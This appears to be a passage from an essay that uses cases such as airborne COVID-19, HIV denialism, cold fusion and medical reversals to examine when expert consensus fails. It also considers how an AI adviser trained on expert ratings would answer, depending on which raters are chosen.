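The useful next step had also changed, from comparing more slides to finding a drug combination that worked in more than 70% of cases without causing resistance. Raters on both sides could have approved trials of such combinations. Rating advice after the results were in was now practical, because each new group of patients would show within a year whether the advice had been good.

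### One adviser for every doctor

Zollman's model does not include a shared adviser, so the following example is an inference from it. Suppose ten doctors each treat ten patients per round, and eight prefer the acid drug while two prefer the antibiotic. Without an adviser, the two give the antibiotic to 20 patients per round, so the community learns from up to 2,000 such patients over 100 rounds.

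Suppose all ten doctors follow an agent trained on their own approval. If raters split 80 to 20 against the antibiotic, then under the formula from Slocum and colleagues, with β = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, the agent recommends it about once in a million answers. Over 100 rounds the doctors treat 10,000 patients, and the expected number who get the antibiotic is about 0.01. This is worse than full sharing in Zollman's model, where the community sees the dissenters' first results before it gives up. Doctors who follow the agent almost certainly see no results for the antibiotic, and retraining the agent on their later opinions would not help, because those opinions would reflect the same lack of data.

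The effect depends on doctors following the agent's advice. If they followed it only half the time and otherwise used their own judgement, the two dissenters would still treat about 1,000 patients with the antibiotic, which is plenty. The effect also depends on the agent giving every doctor the same answer. It could instead ask two of the ten doctors to enrol their patients in a trial while the rest used the treatment that looked better. This would keep both options under test more reliably than accidental differences of opinion among the doctors. But the agent's raters would need to reward it for the trial, and keep doing so through any early run of bad luck like Anna's.

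The model does not cover how the bacterium was discovered. In 1979 Warren was looking at a blue line that his colleagues could not see, not choosing between treatments. An agent trained on those colleagues' approval would probably have told a pathologist that bacteria do not grow in the stomach and that the line was contamination. Warren had the silver stain available and used it because he was curious.

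## Airborne spread of COVID-19, 2020 to 2024

Most ulcer specialists took about ten years to accept a bacterial cause. Health agencies revised their account of how COVID-19 spreads in less than two years, but by then they had based much of their pandemic advice on the earlier account.

A respiratory virus can spread in three ways. A cough can spray drops into someone's eyes, nose or mouth. People can pick up the virus by touching a surface or another person. In airborne transmission, they breathe in aerosols, particles small enough to float, some of them for hours. In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) said that COVID-19 spread by spray and touch, and denied that it was airborne except during certain medical procedures. Dissenters held that ordinary breathing and talking also spread it through the air.

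### WHO's position in March 2020

At a press conference on 11 February 2020, WHO's director-general said the new virus was airborne, then corrected himself: "Sorry, I used the military word". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* explains that WHO also advises on biological weapons, and in that work it treats unknown respiratory pathogens as airborne until evidence shows otherwise. On 28 March, WHO posted on social media that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne", labelled this a fact, and called the opposite view misinformation.

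WHO's scientific brief a day later, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), was more careful. It noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. A laboratory experiment had found live virus in aerosols after three hours, but WHO objected that the machine producing them did not reproduce a human cough. It asked for further studies of the air in patients' rooms. It also acknowledged that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its European counterpart recommended airborne precautions for all care of COVID-19 patients. The agencies therefore disagreed about precautions while WHO was presenting the question as settled.

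### The case for droplets

Conly, Seto and colleagues (2020), in *Use of medical face masks versus particulate respirators*, set out a case against airborne spread that many infection-control specialists found convincing. Infected people passed the virus to only 3–10% of their household contacts. Each case led to 2 to 2.5 others on average, compared with 12 to 18 for measles, which is airborne. Two infected passengers took a 15-hour flight with about 350 people on board, and investigators found no onward infections. A coughing patient exposed 71 staff and 49 other patients during 35 hours on an open ward before being diagnosed, with no known infections. In another hospital, 41 workers attended a difficult intubation, most in ordinary medical masks, and none caught the virus. Nobody had yet recovered live virus from the air around patients.

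The comparison with measles is weak because an airborne disease need not be highly contagious. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) points out that tuberculosis spreads only through the air and is less contagious than COVID-19. It adds that nobody had recovered live measles or chickenpox virus from room air either.

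The uneventful flight and hospital exposures are better evidence, but infected people vary enormously in how much virus they exhale. If only one in five exhaled enough to infect others across a room, three randomly chosen patients would all be harmless at that distance about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A few such reports therefore cannot rule out airborne spread.

Conly and colleagues also had practical reasons for caution. Respirators, the tight-fitting masks that filter out small particles, were scarce, costly and tiring to wear. Trials had found no clear advantage over medical masks against respiratory infections, and in some studies most staff wore respirators incorrectly. These were good reasons to save respirators for the most dangerous procedures, but they weren't evidence about whether the virus was in the air. The CDC separated the two questions by recommending respirators for all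 care of COVID-19 patients and accepting medical masks when respirators ran short.

### The five-micron boundary

In its brief, WHO defined airborne particles as those smaller than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and said they could travel more than a metre. It called particles larger than 5 to 10 microns respiratory droplets and associated them with spread within a metre.

In still air, the time a small particle takes to fall is roughly proportional to one over the square of its diameter. Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, cite figures published in 1934 by the American engineer William Wells, in which a 10-micron particle takes 10 minutes to fall 2 metres. For a diameter of d microns, the time in minutes is therefore about

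t = 10 × (10/d)².

A 5-micron particle takes about 40 minutes to fall that far, a 30-micron particle about one minute, and a 100-micron particle about 6 seconds. Indoor air is never still, so many particles stay airborne longer. Wells put the boundary between falling drops and floating particles at about 100 microns, and modern estimates range from 60 to 100. A 100-micron drop has 8,000 times the volume of a 5-micron one, so WHO's 5-micron boundary misclassified a large range of particles.

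Guidelines that used the 5-micron figure often cited Wells, but his 1934 papers do not contain it. Randall and colleagues traced it to workplace studies of the 1930s and 1940s, which found that only particles of about 1 to 5 microns reach the deepest parts of the lungs. Tuberculosis has to reach those parts to infect someone, and in the 1960s it was the only major disease that doctors accepted as airborne. Later writers apparently confused the size of particles that reach deep into the lungs with the size of particles that stay in the air. Randall and colleagues found no document that explicitly makes this switch, so their account is a plausible reconstruction, but the boundary contradicts the physics regardless of its origin.

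### How doctors came to distrust the air

Jimenez and colleagues trace the resistance to the idea of airborne spread to Charles Chapin, an American health official whose 1910 book on infection became a standard guide. For centuries doctors had blamed bad air for cholera, malaria and childbed fever, and all three had turned out to spread in other ways. The confirmation of Semmelweis's central claim became part of the case against airborne disease. Chapin also complained that people would not take care to avoid contact while they believed that the air carried infection. He proposed discarding airborne spread as a working hypothesis, and took the ease of infection at close range as evidence for spread by sprayed droplets.

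Close-range infection cannot show whether a disease spreads by droplets or aerosols, because exhaled aerosols are also most concentrated near the person breathing them out. Alexander Langmuir, who later led epidemiology at the CDC, worked on wartime studies in which researchers reduced crowding in military barracks, saw less illness and credited the reduction in droplets. They mistakenly assumed that spacing would make no difference to an airborne disease, although it dilutes aerosols too.

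Proving that a disease was airborne took far more work. For two years, Wells and two colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three a month became infected. Other guinea pigs breathed the same air after ultraviolet light had disinfected it, and none became infected. The result, published in 1962, persuaded doctors that tuberculosis was airborne, but most did not accept that measles and chickenpox were airborne until the 1980s. Doctors accepted droplet transmission without a comparable test. Jimenez and colleagues cite a review that found no direct evidence that large droplets transmitted any disease.

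Several of the people who wrote this history had campaigned against WHO's position. Four of the five people who wrote Randall and colleagues' paper, including Randall, also helped write it, so the two accounts are not independent. The history's explanation of WHO's motives is also less well supported than its physics. For example, the only direct support quoted for its suggestion that some authorities wanted to save face is a private remark by an adviser to one national government.

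### The appeal and the outbreaks

On 7 February 2020 the Chinese aerosol scientist Junji Cao told Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Brisbane, that he feared the authorities would overlook airborne spread. Two leading journals rejected their commentary before a third published it. On 1 April Morawska and 35 other experts petitioned WHO, which replied two weeks later that airborne spread was mainly limited to procedures such as intubation, according to the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP.

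Morawska and Milton (2020) made the appeal public on 6 July in *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, with the support of 237 other scientists. They argued that other respiratory viruses survive in aerosols, that SARS-CoV-2 remained infectious in droplets smaller than 5 microns, and that there was "every reason to expect" it to behave like the others. A clinical review dated the same day, *Risk of SARS-CoV-2 transmission by aerosols, the rational use of masks*, still concluded that the virus spread by droplets rather than aerosols.

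The most informative outbreaks were those in which people caught the virus without meeting. Morawska's university described one in a restaurant where three separate groups of diners became infected (QUT, 2020). Researchers studied video recordings, found no contact between the groups, and modelled how the air could have carried the virus. Later, people in quarantine hotels caught it from guests they had never met. These cases resembled the evidence that had finally changed doctors' minds about measles. Hospitals also reported infections among staff who wore surgical masks and eye protection.

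Official statements changed in small steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | WHO accepts that airborne spread is possible outside medical procedures but considers it unlikely |
| September 2020 | The CDC accepts airborne spread on its website, then removes the statement three days later |
| November 2020 | WHO promotes ventilation without explaining why |
| April–May 2021 | WHO and then the CDC accept that inhaling aerosols is an important route |
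| December 2021 | A WHO web page clearly describes short-range and long-range airborne spread |

In November 2022 WHO's departing chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said that its delay in acknowledging aerosols was her biggest regret.

### Choosing the raters

In April 2020, an agent's answer on whether COVID-19 was airborne would have depended more on its raters' disciplines than on the countries they came from, which would have partly determined its answer on continental drift. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, most members of WHO's expert group on infection control were clinicians with a background in hospital infections. Randall and colleagues note that WHO's infection-control committee had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission.

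Suppose a developer hires 90 infection-control doctors and 10 aerosol scientists to compare two answers, one that the virus spreads substantially through shared air and one that it does not. If 10% of the doctors and 90% of the aerosol scientists prefer the airborne answer, it gets 18 of the 100 votes. The table below applies the formula from Slocum and colleagues, with β = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, to that panel and three others.

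| Aerosol scientists per 100 raters | Raters who prefer the airborne answer | How often the agent gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | About once in 4 million answers |
| 40 | 42% | 4% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 58% | 96% |

If 20 aerosol scientists replace 20 doctors as raters, the agent goes from almost always denying airborne spread to almost always asserting it, even though no rater has changed their mind and no new evidence has appeared. With equal numbers of each, the agent tells half its users that the virus is airborne and the other half that it is not, when it should tell all of them that the experts disagree.

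A better approach would be to divide the question. Aerosol scientists can say how long a 20-micron particle floats, and infection-control doctors can say how reliably tired staff wear respirators. Neither group alone can work out how much of the spread is airborne, which also requires epidemiologists to study outbreaks. However, the 36 petitioners included clinicians and infection-control specialists, so job titles are only a rough guide to opinion.

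### Rating an agent in April 2020

A developer building a health adviser would most naturally have hired infection-control doctors. By mid-April, a well-informed agent could reasonably have thought there was at least a 50% chance that airborne spread was important. That estimate and the verdicts that follow are inferences.

Experts rating the answers immediately would have favoured the droplet answer. A medical review from that month, *Medical masks vs N95 respirators for preventing COVID‐19 in healthcare workers*, said spread was "believed to be mainly through large respiratory droplets".

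Raters giving considered ratings should have corrected the 5-micron boundary within an afternoon, since anyone could check Wells's fall times. But their ratings might not have changed the overall answer on airborne spread. By August, Conly and colleagues had read the main papers arguing for airborne spread, and they still rejected it. They wanted proof that virus from the air could replicate and infect people, but did not ask for equally direct proof that sprayed droplets caused infections. To change the answer, raters would have had to apply the same standard to both routes.

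The next-step rating would have depended on which study the agent proposed. WHO wanted researchers to look for live virus in the air of patients' rooms. This test could easily miss a real effect, as the failure to recover airborne measles virus shows, and the measurements of Greenland's longitude had the same weakness. Detailed studies of outbreaks among people who had never met were more informative, and infection-control doctors already investigated outbreaks. Raters could also have approved of opening windows in the meantime, since it was inexpensive and did not use up respirators.

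Raters who waited for results would still have rewarded an agent with the wrong theory for some of its advice, because keeping people apart reduces infection whether droplets or aerosols carry the virus. Braun's clinic similarly kept mortality low while he rejected Semmelweis's theory. The two theories of COVID-19 transmission led to different advice about ventilation, masks for people sitting far apart indoors, and plastic screens, which block droplets but can worsen airborne spread. Raters would have detected the agent's error only if they had checked the results of that advice separately.

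### When expert labels go out of date

Preference labels collected in spring 2020 would have trained a reward model to favor "not airborne" as the better answer. WHO's March brief identified the earlier version it updated and was set to expire after two years, but WHO replaced it with *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (2020) just over three months later. A label that records only the rater's choice does not show that the guidance behind it has changed.

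Adding new labels to the old ones corrects the agent slowly. Suppose the developer has 1,000 old labels, 18% of which favour the airborne answer, and collects new ones, 90% of which do. If the reward model learns the overall share, the developer needs 800 new labels for the two answers to have equal shares, and about 1,500 before the agent gives the airborne answer 99% of the time at the same β. Removing the old labels would be quicker, but the developer would have to find them all. Some would be comparisons of advice about cleaning groceries, installing screens or wearing masks in offices, and might never mention how the virus spreads. The developer would then have to retrain both the reward model and the agent.

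Someone would also have to decide when to relabel. Waiting for WHO to describe airborne spread clearly would have delayed the change until December 2021. A developer who acted on the July 2020 appeal would have been right, but would have needed a rule for choosing which open letters to trust.

WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024) shows how much work it can take to agree on labels. WHO began the consultation in November 2021 and involved 41 experts from fields including infection control, epidemiology, physics and engineering. One draft received 523 comments. The final report, published in April 2024 with the support of four other public health agencies, abandoned the size boundary. It uses "through the air" as the general term and divides it into "airborne transmission/inhalation", at any distance, and "direct deposition", in which particles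 land on the mouth, nose or eyes at short range.

The experts did not agree on what this meant for protective equipment. If people can inhale infectious particles at short range, a cautious hospital might have to give respirators to everyone at risk, which many countries could not afford. WHO left that question to later consultations. A developer could use the report to relabel answers about how COVID-19 spreads, but not about what a nurse should wear when treating patients.

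## Dissent that was wrong, and how often consensus falls

Lists of vindicated dissenters make dissent look more reliable than it is, because they leave out the qualified, persistent dissenters who were wrong. They include the people who were right about hand disinfection, continental drift, the ulcer bacterium and airborne COVID-19, but not Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS, or the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, who announced cold fusion. Both of these failed claims are well documented. An agent trained on expert approval would probably have handled both well, and its advice on HIV could have saved many lives in South Africa.

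### Peter Duesberg and HIV

Duesberg had better credentials than most dissenters. He was a molecular biologist at Berkeley, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and an authority on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. From 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless, and he came to blame AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug doctors used against the virus. He also objected that HIV had not met Koch's postulates, the rules Marshall had tried to satisfy by drinking his bacteria.

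That objection had some force at first, because nobody could deliberately infect a healthy person with HIV. Accidental infections later supplied much of the missing evidence. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* cites cases among laboratory workers and dental patients, as well as animal models of infection. Haemophiliacs provided a natural comparison, since some had received contaminated clotting factor and others had not. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues reported that among British patients with severe haemophilia, yearly deaths stayed at about 8 per 1,000 in the uninfected but reached 81 per 1,000 in the infected. Recreational drugs could hardly explain a tenfold difference between two groups with the same inherited disease.

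By the late 1990s, combinations of antiretroviral drugs were controlling HIV, and researchers expected denial that it caused AIDS to fade. But Thabo Mbeki, who became president of South Africa in 1999, and his health minister questioned whether HIV caused AIDS and whether the drugs were safe, and they delayed the drugs' introduction. Around the time he took office, 20% of the country's pregnant women were HIV-positive. *A socio-political history of South Africa’s National Health Insurance* traces Mbeki's interest in denialism to a newspaper article by a magistrate with no medical training, who drew on American denialists' arguments. According to *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*, Duesberg and his fellow denialist David Rasnick sat on his advisory panel.

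The usual estimate is that at least 330,000 people died as a result. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* explains that the researchers compared the number of people who received antiretrovirals between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated. The shortfall led to the loss of about 2.2 million years of life, or nearly 7 years per person. Another 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government did not give their mothers nevirapine, which reduces transmission at birth. Those babies lost 1.6 million years of life, about 46 each. *Conspiracy beliefs and knowledge about HIV origins among adolescents in Soweto* cites a separate estimate, by Nicoli Nattrass, that an earlier programme would have prevented 171,000 infections.

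The figure of 330,000 is uncertain because it depends on a judgement about what was feasible. It also measures the effect of a policy, and Duesberg was only one influence on that policy. The previous health minister was already resisting drugs for pregnant women when Mbeki read the magistrate's article, which defended that minister. Duesberg's arguments may have served partly to justify a decision the government already favoured. Even so, a small fraction of that toll would outweigh the harm from most mistaken scientific claims.

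### Rating an agent on HIV in 2000

Suppose South Africa's health ministry had consulted an agent rated by HIV specialists in 2000. Under immediate rating, the agent would have said that HIV causes AIDS and recommended the drugs. More than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed the Durban Declaration affirming that link the same year, as *“Make America Healthy Again” will make the world sicker* recounts. Under considered rating, the agent would have given the same answer, because Duesberg's full case looked weaker when compared with the haemophilia figures. These verdicts are inferences, but the evidence for them is much less ambiguous than in the cases where dissenters were vindicated.

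Rating next steps is riskier here than in the earlier cases. An expert who approves of every request for more research would have approved of Mbeki's panel, which was supposed to investigate a disputed question. But treatment already existed. In a Ugandan trial reported in 1999, a single dose of nevirapine for mother and baby roughly halved transmission compared with a short course of AZT. If the estimate of 330,000 deaths is right, the delay killed an average of 55,000 people a year. Raters would have needed to approve studies of how to deliver the drugs and reject studies that postponed them. Rating the work after results came in would have worked well, since tests could show within months whether a baby was infected.

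This protection depends on who picks the raters. Suppose the starting model had learned from the medical literature and gave the correct answer 99% of the time. Under the formula from Slocum and colleagues, with β = 0.1, training on an evenly split panel would leave its accuracy at 99%. A panel that favoured the denialist answer by 60 to 40 would cut it to 63%, and one that favoured it by 70 to 30 would cut it to 2%. A government that wanted to hear Duesberg's view could therefore have trained an agent to repeat it by picking raters who favoured it.

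### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, Fleischmann and Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed electricity through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Their electrode was made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They claimed to have produced hundreds of times more heat than chemistry could explain (Greshko, 2019, *Cold fusion remains elusive*).

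Physicists had two main objections to cold fusion. First, deuterium nuclei repel each other, and in known fusion reactions they need temperatures of millions of degrees to get close enough to fuse. Second, the cells emitted too little radiation. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time, and each reaction yields about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average. One watt of fusion heat therefore requires about 1.7 trillion reactions a second and produces more than 800 billion neutrons a second, enough to give someone next to the cell a fatal dose within hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported far too few neutrons to match the heat. Supporters proposed that nearly all the reactions produced ordinary helium and passed their energy to the metal as heat, but no accepted theory explained how.

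Other laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment. "Everybody jumped on this topic", the fusion physicist Hans-Stephan Bosch told Greshko. Bosch found nothing to confirm the claim and published that result. In November 1989 a panel convened by the US Department of Energy advised against any special funding. A small group of believers carried on, with their own meetings and journals.

Matt Trevithick, a manager at Google, thought the case had closed too quickly. In 2015 he assembled about 30 researchers from several North American laboratories, and Google spent $10 million on the work. They published their findings in *Nature* as *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019). They tested three claims:

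- Supporters held that excess heat appears when palladium contains at least seven deuterium atoms for every eight of its own. Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019) reports that the team exceeded this level only twice in several dozen tests.
- Italian researchers had reported excess heat from metal powders heated in hydrogen. The team built calorimeters, which measure heat, and tested 420 samples. None gave clear evidence of excess heat.
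- Researchers at Los Alamos had reported tritium, a product of fusion, from a palladium wire in an electrified deuterium gas. The team ran similar experiments for weeks and found no increase.

The second result is strong evidence against the claims for metal powders under the conditions tested, because those claims were of more than 10% excess heat and the calorimeters could detect about 8%. The first is weaker evidence, because the team could seldom create the conditions that supposedly produce the heat. The researchers concluded that the original debunking was "perhaps premature", but also thought continued scepticism was justified. Thirty years without one experiment that other laboratories can reliably repeat is probably better evidence against cold fusion than any single null result.

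The work had useful by-products. The team found that measuring deuterium in palladium by electrical resistance, the usual method, gave errors, so they used X-rays instead. In 2025 the same laboratory used electrochemistry to load more deuterium into a palladium target while firing a beam of deuterium at it. Nature Asia (2025) reports that this increased fusion by 15% on average, with an output of a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input. The deuterium did fuse, but the beam supplied the energy to start the reaction, so the result does not vindicate the 1989 claim.

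### Rating an agent on cold fusion in 1989

In the first week, immediate ratings from physicists might have made an agent too enthusiastic. The physicist Amitava Bhattacharjee recalled that the announcement "got us all really excited". A considered rating would have lowered the agent's confidence as soon as someone worked out how many neutrons to expect. Laboratories then repeated the experiment with neutron detectors, and nobody had to persuade them to. By the end of 1989, all four ratings would have rewarded an agent for advising governments and investors not to fund cold fusion. Utah had already put $5 million into a cold fusion institute, which closed in 1991.

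A well-designed next-step rating might also have supported Google's project. Two of the engineers involved had argued that 10% of energy research money should go to risky ideas that might work. $10 million would be a fair price for a 1 in 10,000 chance at a source of cheap energy worth more than $100 billion. But the subject had such a bad reputation that Trevithick's team kept the work secret for years, even from some members of their own laboratories, so immediate ratings would have discouraged it.

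### Dissenters who invoke Semmelweis

People still compare dissenters with Semmelweis, even after Duesberg and the cold fusion chemists turned out to be wrong. In Sensible Medicine's *The Semmelweis Effect and The Great Barrington Declaration*, the surgeon Edward Livingston calls the health economist Jay Bhattacharya "a modern day Semmelweis". In October 2020 Bhattacharya and two colleagues issued the declaration, which opposed broad COVID-19 restrictions. They proposed that people at low risk resume normal life and build up immunity through infection, while society protected the vulnerable. Livingston quotes the officials who dismissed the plan as dangerous, and concludes that its proponents were right.

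Science-Based Medicine objects that Livingston never describes the central proposal, which was to let the virus spread among the young and healthy. Its proponents promised herd immunity within three to six months but offered no practical way to protect everyone else. A political appointment is not evidence about infections, though some of Bhattacharya's defenders took his nomination to lead the US National Institutes of Health as vindication.

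The declaration is also hard to score as correct or mistaken dissent because it combined predictions with a judgement about what was worth sacrificing. Raters could score the predicted date of herd immunity, but they could not use epidemiology alone to decide how many jobs or school days saved would justify one more death.

Livingston's other examples show how loosely people apply the comparison. He includes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who disputed that smoking causes lung cancer. But by the late 1950s Fisher was one of the few scientists still unconvinced, so he was the mistaken dissenter. He also smoked and advised the tobacco industry. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* notes that dissent has since become a political tool for challenging scientific evidence, including on tobacco. Livingston also lists Erich Mühe, who pioneered keyhole removal of the gall bladder in Germany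 and met fierce opposition. The operation is now standard, but Science-Based Medicine points out that surgeons adopted it before trials had shown it was safe, so Mühe's critics had a reasonable concern.

In a footnote, Livingston concedes that there are "innumerable examples" of people who were ostracised for ideas without merit. This undermines the comparison, because if innumerable failed dissenters also met hostility, hostility alone is little evidence that a dissenter is right.

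### How often trials overturn medical practice

The best counts of how often accepted practice fails come from medicine. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, read every original article that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. The practice was no better than a lesser treatment in 146 of these, a result they call a reversal, and it was better in 138. The other 79 were inconclusive.

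Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to 3,017 randomised trials. They set aside 1,373 trials of new practices and 1,229 trials of established practices with favourable or unclear results. Of the 415 possible reversals left, they dropped 19 that systematic reviews contradicted. The remaining 396 are 13% of all the trials and 24% of those that tested established practices. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, a similar search of cancer journals, found 64 reversals.

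| Search | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one journal | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These shares do not mean that a quarter or more of medicine is wrong. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, not ones like setting broken legs, and editors of leading journals like surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or at least some doctors used it outside trials. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of their reversals, were inconclusive for 28%, and did not exist for the rest.

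Some of the reversals are also less decisive than others. One trial offered women yearly mammograms from about the age of 40 and found 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer. Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed it as a reversal because the margin of error, from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more, included no effect, but it also included a substantial benefit. A trial of compression stockings after a stroke is more convincing. Blood clots were about as common in patients with stockings (10%) as in those without (10.5%), and problems such as skin damage were more common (5% compared with 1%).

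The important distinction for an AI adviser is between doubting a treatment and proposing a new theory. Most reversals vindicated people who said a treatment did less than doctors thought, and few vindicated anyone who, like Marshall and Duesberg, had a rival theory of the disease. An AI that questions an untested treatment is therefore much more likely to be right than one that denies the cause of AIDS. Training on expert approval could suppress both kinds of doubt if the experts like the treatment.

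### Peanuts and infants

Expert advice can be reversed without an outsider, as happened with peanuts. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against giving peanuts to children at high risk of allergy before the age of three. British officials had given similar advice in 1998. No trial had tested the advice, which seemed prudent because a child cannot react to a food they do not eat.

Peanut allergy became more common anyway. In 2008 Gideon Lack, a London allergist, and his colleagues reported that it affected 1.85% of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and 0.17% of those in Israel, where infants commonly eat a peanut snack. The two groups had similar ancestry, but other differences between the countries could have contributed to the gap. The American academy withdrew its advice the same year for lack of evidence, but did not recommend giving infants peanuts early.

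Lack's group had already begun a trial called LEAP, and published the results in 2015. They recruited 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, and randomly assigned them to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until they were five. At that age, 17.2% of the avoiders and 3.2% of the eaters were allergic to peanut. Eating peanut early prevented about one allergy for every seven infants who did so. The trial excluded infants who already reacted strongly to a skin test, so it did not show that peanut was safe for them.

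New guidelines recommended feeding infants peanut early, but the benefit across whole populations has been harder to measure. In Australia, Soriano and colleagues (2022) found that the share of infants who ate peanut before their first birthday rose from 22% to 86%, while peanut allergy fell from 3.1% to 2.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gabryszewski and colleagues (2025) found a much larger fall, of 43%, in peanut allergy diagnoses among young American children. Both studies compared children before and after the guidelines changed, so other trends may have contributed. Most infants are at lower risk than those in the LEAP trial and have less to gain.

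An agent trained on allergists' immediate ratings in 2005 would probably have told parents to avoid peanuts. Considered ratings should have rewarded it for adding that no trial supported the advice. Next-step ratings would have favoured a trial, which allergists did start in 2006. Ratings after results would have misled the agent at first, because an infant who reacts to peanut gets hives right away, while an infant who avoids it seems fine for years. Parents rating the advice after six months would have preferred avoidance, just as patients on cimetidine would have been satisfied at six weeks.

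### Vickers's test for secure claims

In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that a scientific claim will last if it meets two conditions. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to state it without hedging and call it an established scientific fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse in its perspectives. Vickers writes in *What is future-proof science?* (2022) that no claim that met these conditions has ever been overturned, "despite enormous opportunity". A claim that doesn't meet them can still be secure.

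Continental drift looks like a counterexample, because for decades most geologists thought the continents stayed put. Vickers replies that their agreement never reached 95% across a diverse community. The biochemist who writes as KLG (2024) is persuaded by Vickers that drift kept a hidden following through the middle of the century. It also had open supporters, such as du Toit in South Africa. The later agreement that continents move satisfied the test. Vickers points out in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever* that instruments have since measured the motion directly.

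The philosopher David Harker objects that this was partly luck. If geologists had come from slightly different places, a community that met both conditions might have agreed that continents do not drift. Vickers answers in his reply to critics, *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, that such a consensus never actually formed.

Nineteenth-century physics is a harder case, because physicists then agreed on much that relativity and quantum mechanics overturned. Vickers says they were too few, too male and too Western to count as diverse, and suspects that a more diverse community would have been more cautious. He adds that he is free to set the standard as high as he likes. This reply is weak, because he could dismiss any counterexample by deciding afterwards that the community wasn't diverse enough. KLG raises a similar problem with eugenics, which many scientists accepted a century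 ago, although 95% of a diverse community probably never did.

The ulcer case may be the most awkward so far. "Everybody knows the stomach is sterile" sounds like an established fact, and doctors in many countries believed it. Vickers could point to earlier reports of stomach bacteria, but few doctors knew of them. Nobody surveyed gastroenterologists in 1980, so we can't know whether 95% would have called the sterile stomach a fact. His historical record is generally weak in this way, since its percentages for past disputes are guesses. He proposes an institute to survey scientists regularly, which would make the test easier to apply in future.

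In *Learning to Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described several questions on which he had thought of himself as a contrarian and found that specialists already agreed with him or were quickly moving toward his view. He had confused expert opinion with the version of it in the press and official advice. A few examples picked by one writer prove little about science in general. But a developer could make the same mistake by hiring raters who know the guidelines and not the current research.

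Vickers's test would also help check an approval-trained agent, because the agent's answers do not show how strong the agreement among raters is. A user could not tell a claim that 80% of raters prefer from one that 97% prefer, since both would appear in almost every answer. A developer would have to record how the raters split and which disciplines they came from, and have the agent report both.

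### The arithmetic of believing a dissenter

How much evidence a dissenter needs depends on how often such dissenters are right. If 2% of serious dissents are correct, the odds that a new one is correct are 1 to 49. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the dissenter is right than if they are wrong. The ratio must be 49 to reach even odds, and 441 to reach a 90% probability that the dissenter is right.

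The 2% is illustrative. Nobody has a list of all serious dissents, and the share depends on which ones count as serious. Even odds would require a ratio of 199 if the share were 0.5%, and 9 if it were 10%. For doubts about a medical practice that someone has thought worth testing, the reversal counts suggest a share nearer 25%, which would require a ratio of 3.

An unlikely claim can still be probably false after one good trial supports it. Suppose a trial gives a positive result 80% of the time if the dissenter is right and 5% of the time if they are wrong. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the probability of the claim from 2% to about 25%. A second independent positive result raises it to about 84%. This supports the doctors who wanted others to repeat Marshall's trial, although the large difference in relapses made his result stronger evidence than a borderline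 positive.

Repeating an experiment in the same laboratory helps much less. If there is a 10% chance that faulty equipment would produce the effect every time, no number of repeats on that equipment can push the likelihood ratio above 10, so a claim that starts at 2% probability can't get past 17%. This is why cold fusion had to be tested in other laboratories with their own calorimeters.

In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, Alai tries to avoid using starting odds. In 1846 astronomers used Newton's theory to predict where a new planet, Neptune, would appear, and were right to within 1 degree in either direction. A random guess would succeed about once in 180 attempts, so Alai puts the chance that the theory was false at 1 in 180. But that figure is the chance that a false theory would succeed. The chance that a successful theory is false also depends on the starting odds.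 If only 2% of such theories were true, this success would make Newton's theory about 79% likely to be true, not 99.4%. Its starting odds were far better than 2% because it already had a long record of success, but a new dissenter has no such record and cannot ignore the starting odds.

### When the two errors have different costs

Believing a claim and acting on it require different amounts of evidence. Let H be the harm from acting on a claim that turns out to be false, and B the benefit from acting on one that turns out to be true. If a share π of such claims are true, acting is worthwhile when the likelihood ratio exceeds

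((1 − π)/π) × (H/B).

The table gives the required ratio for three balances of harm and benefit.

| Share of dissents that are right | H is 1/100 of B | H equals B | H is 100 times B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 199 | 19,900 |
| 2% | 0.5 | 49 | 4,900 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 9 | 900 |
| 25% | 0.03 | 3 | 300 |

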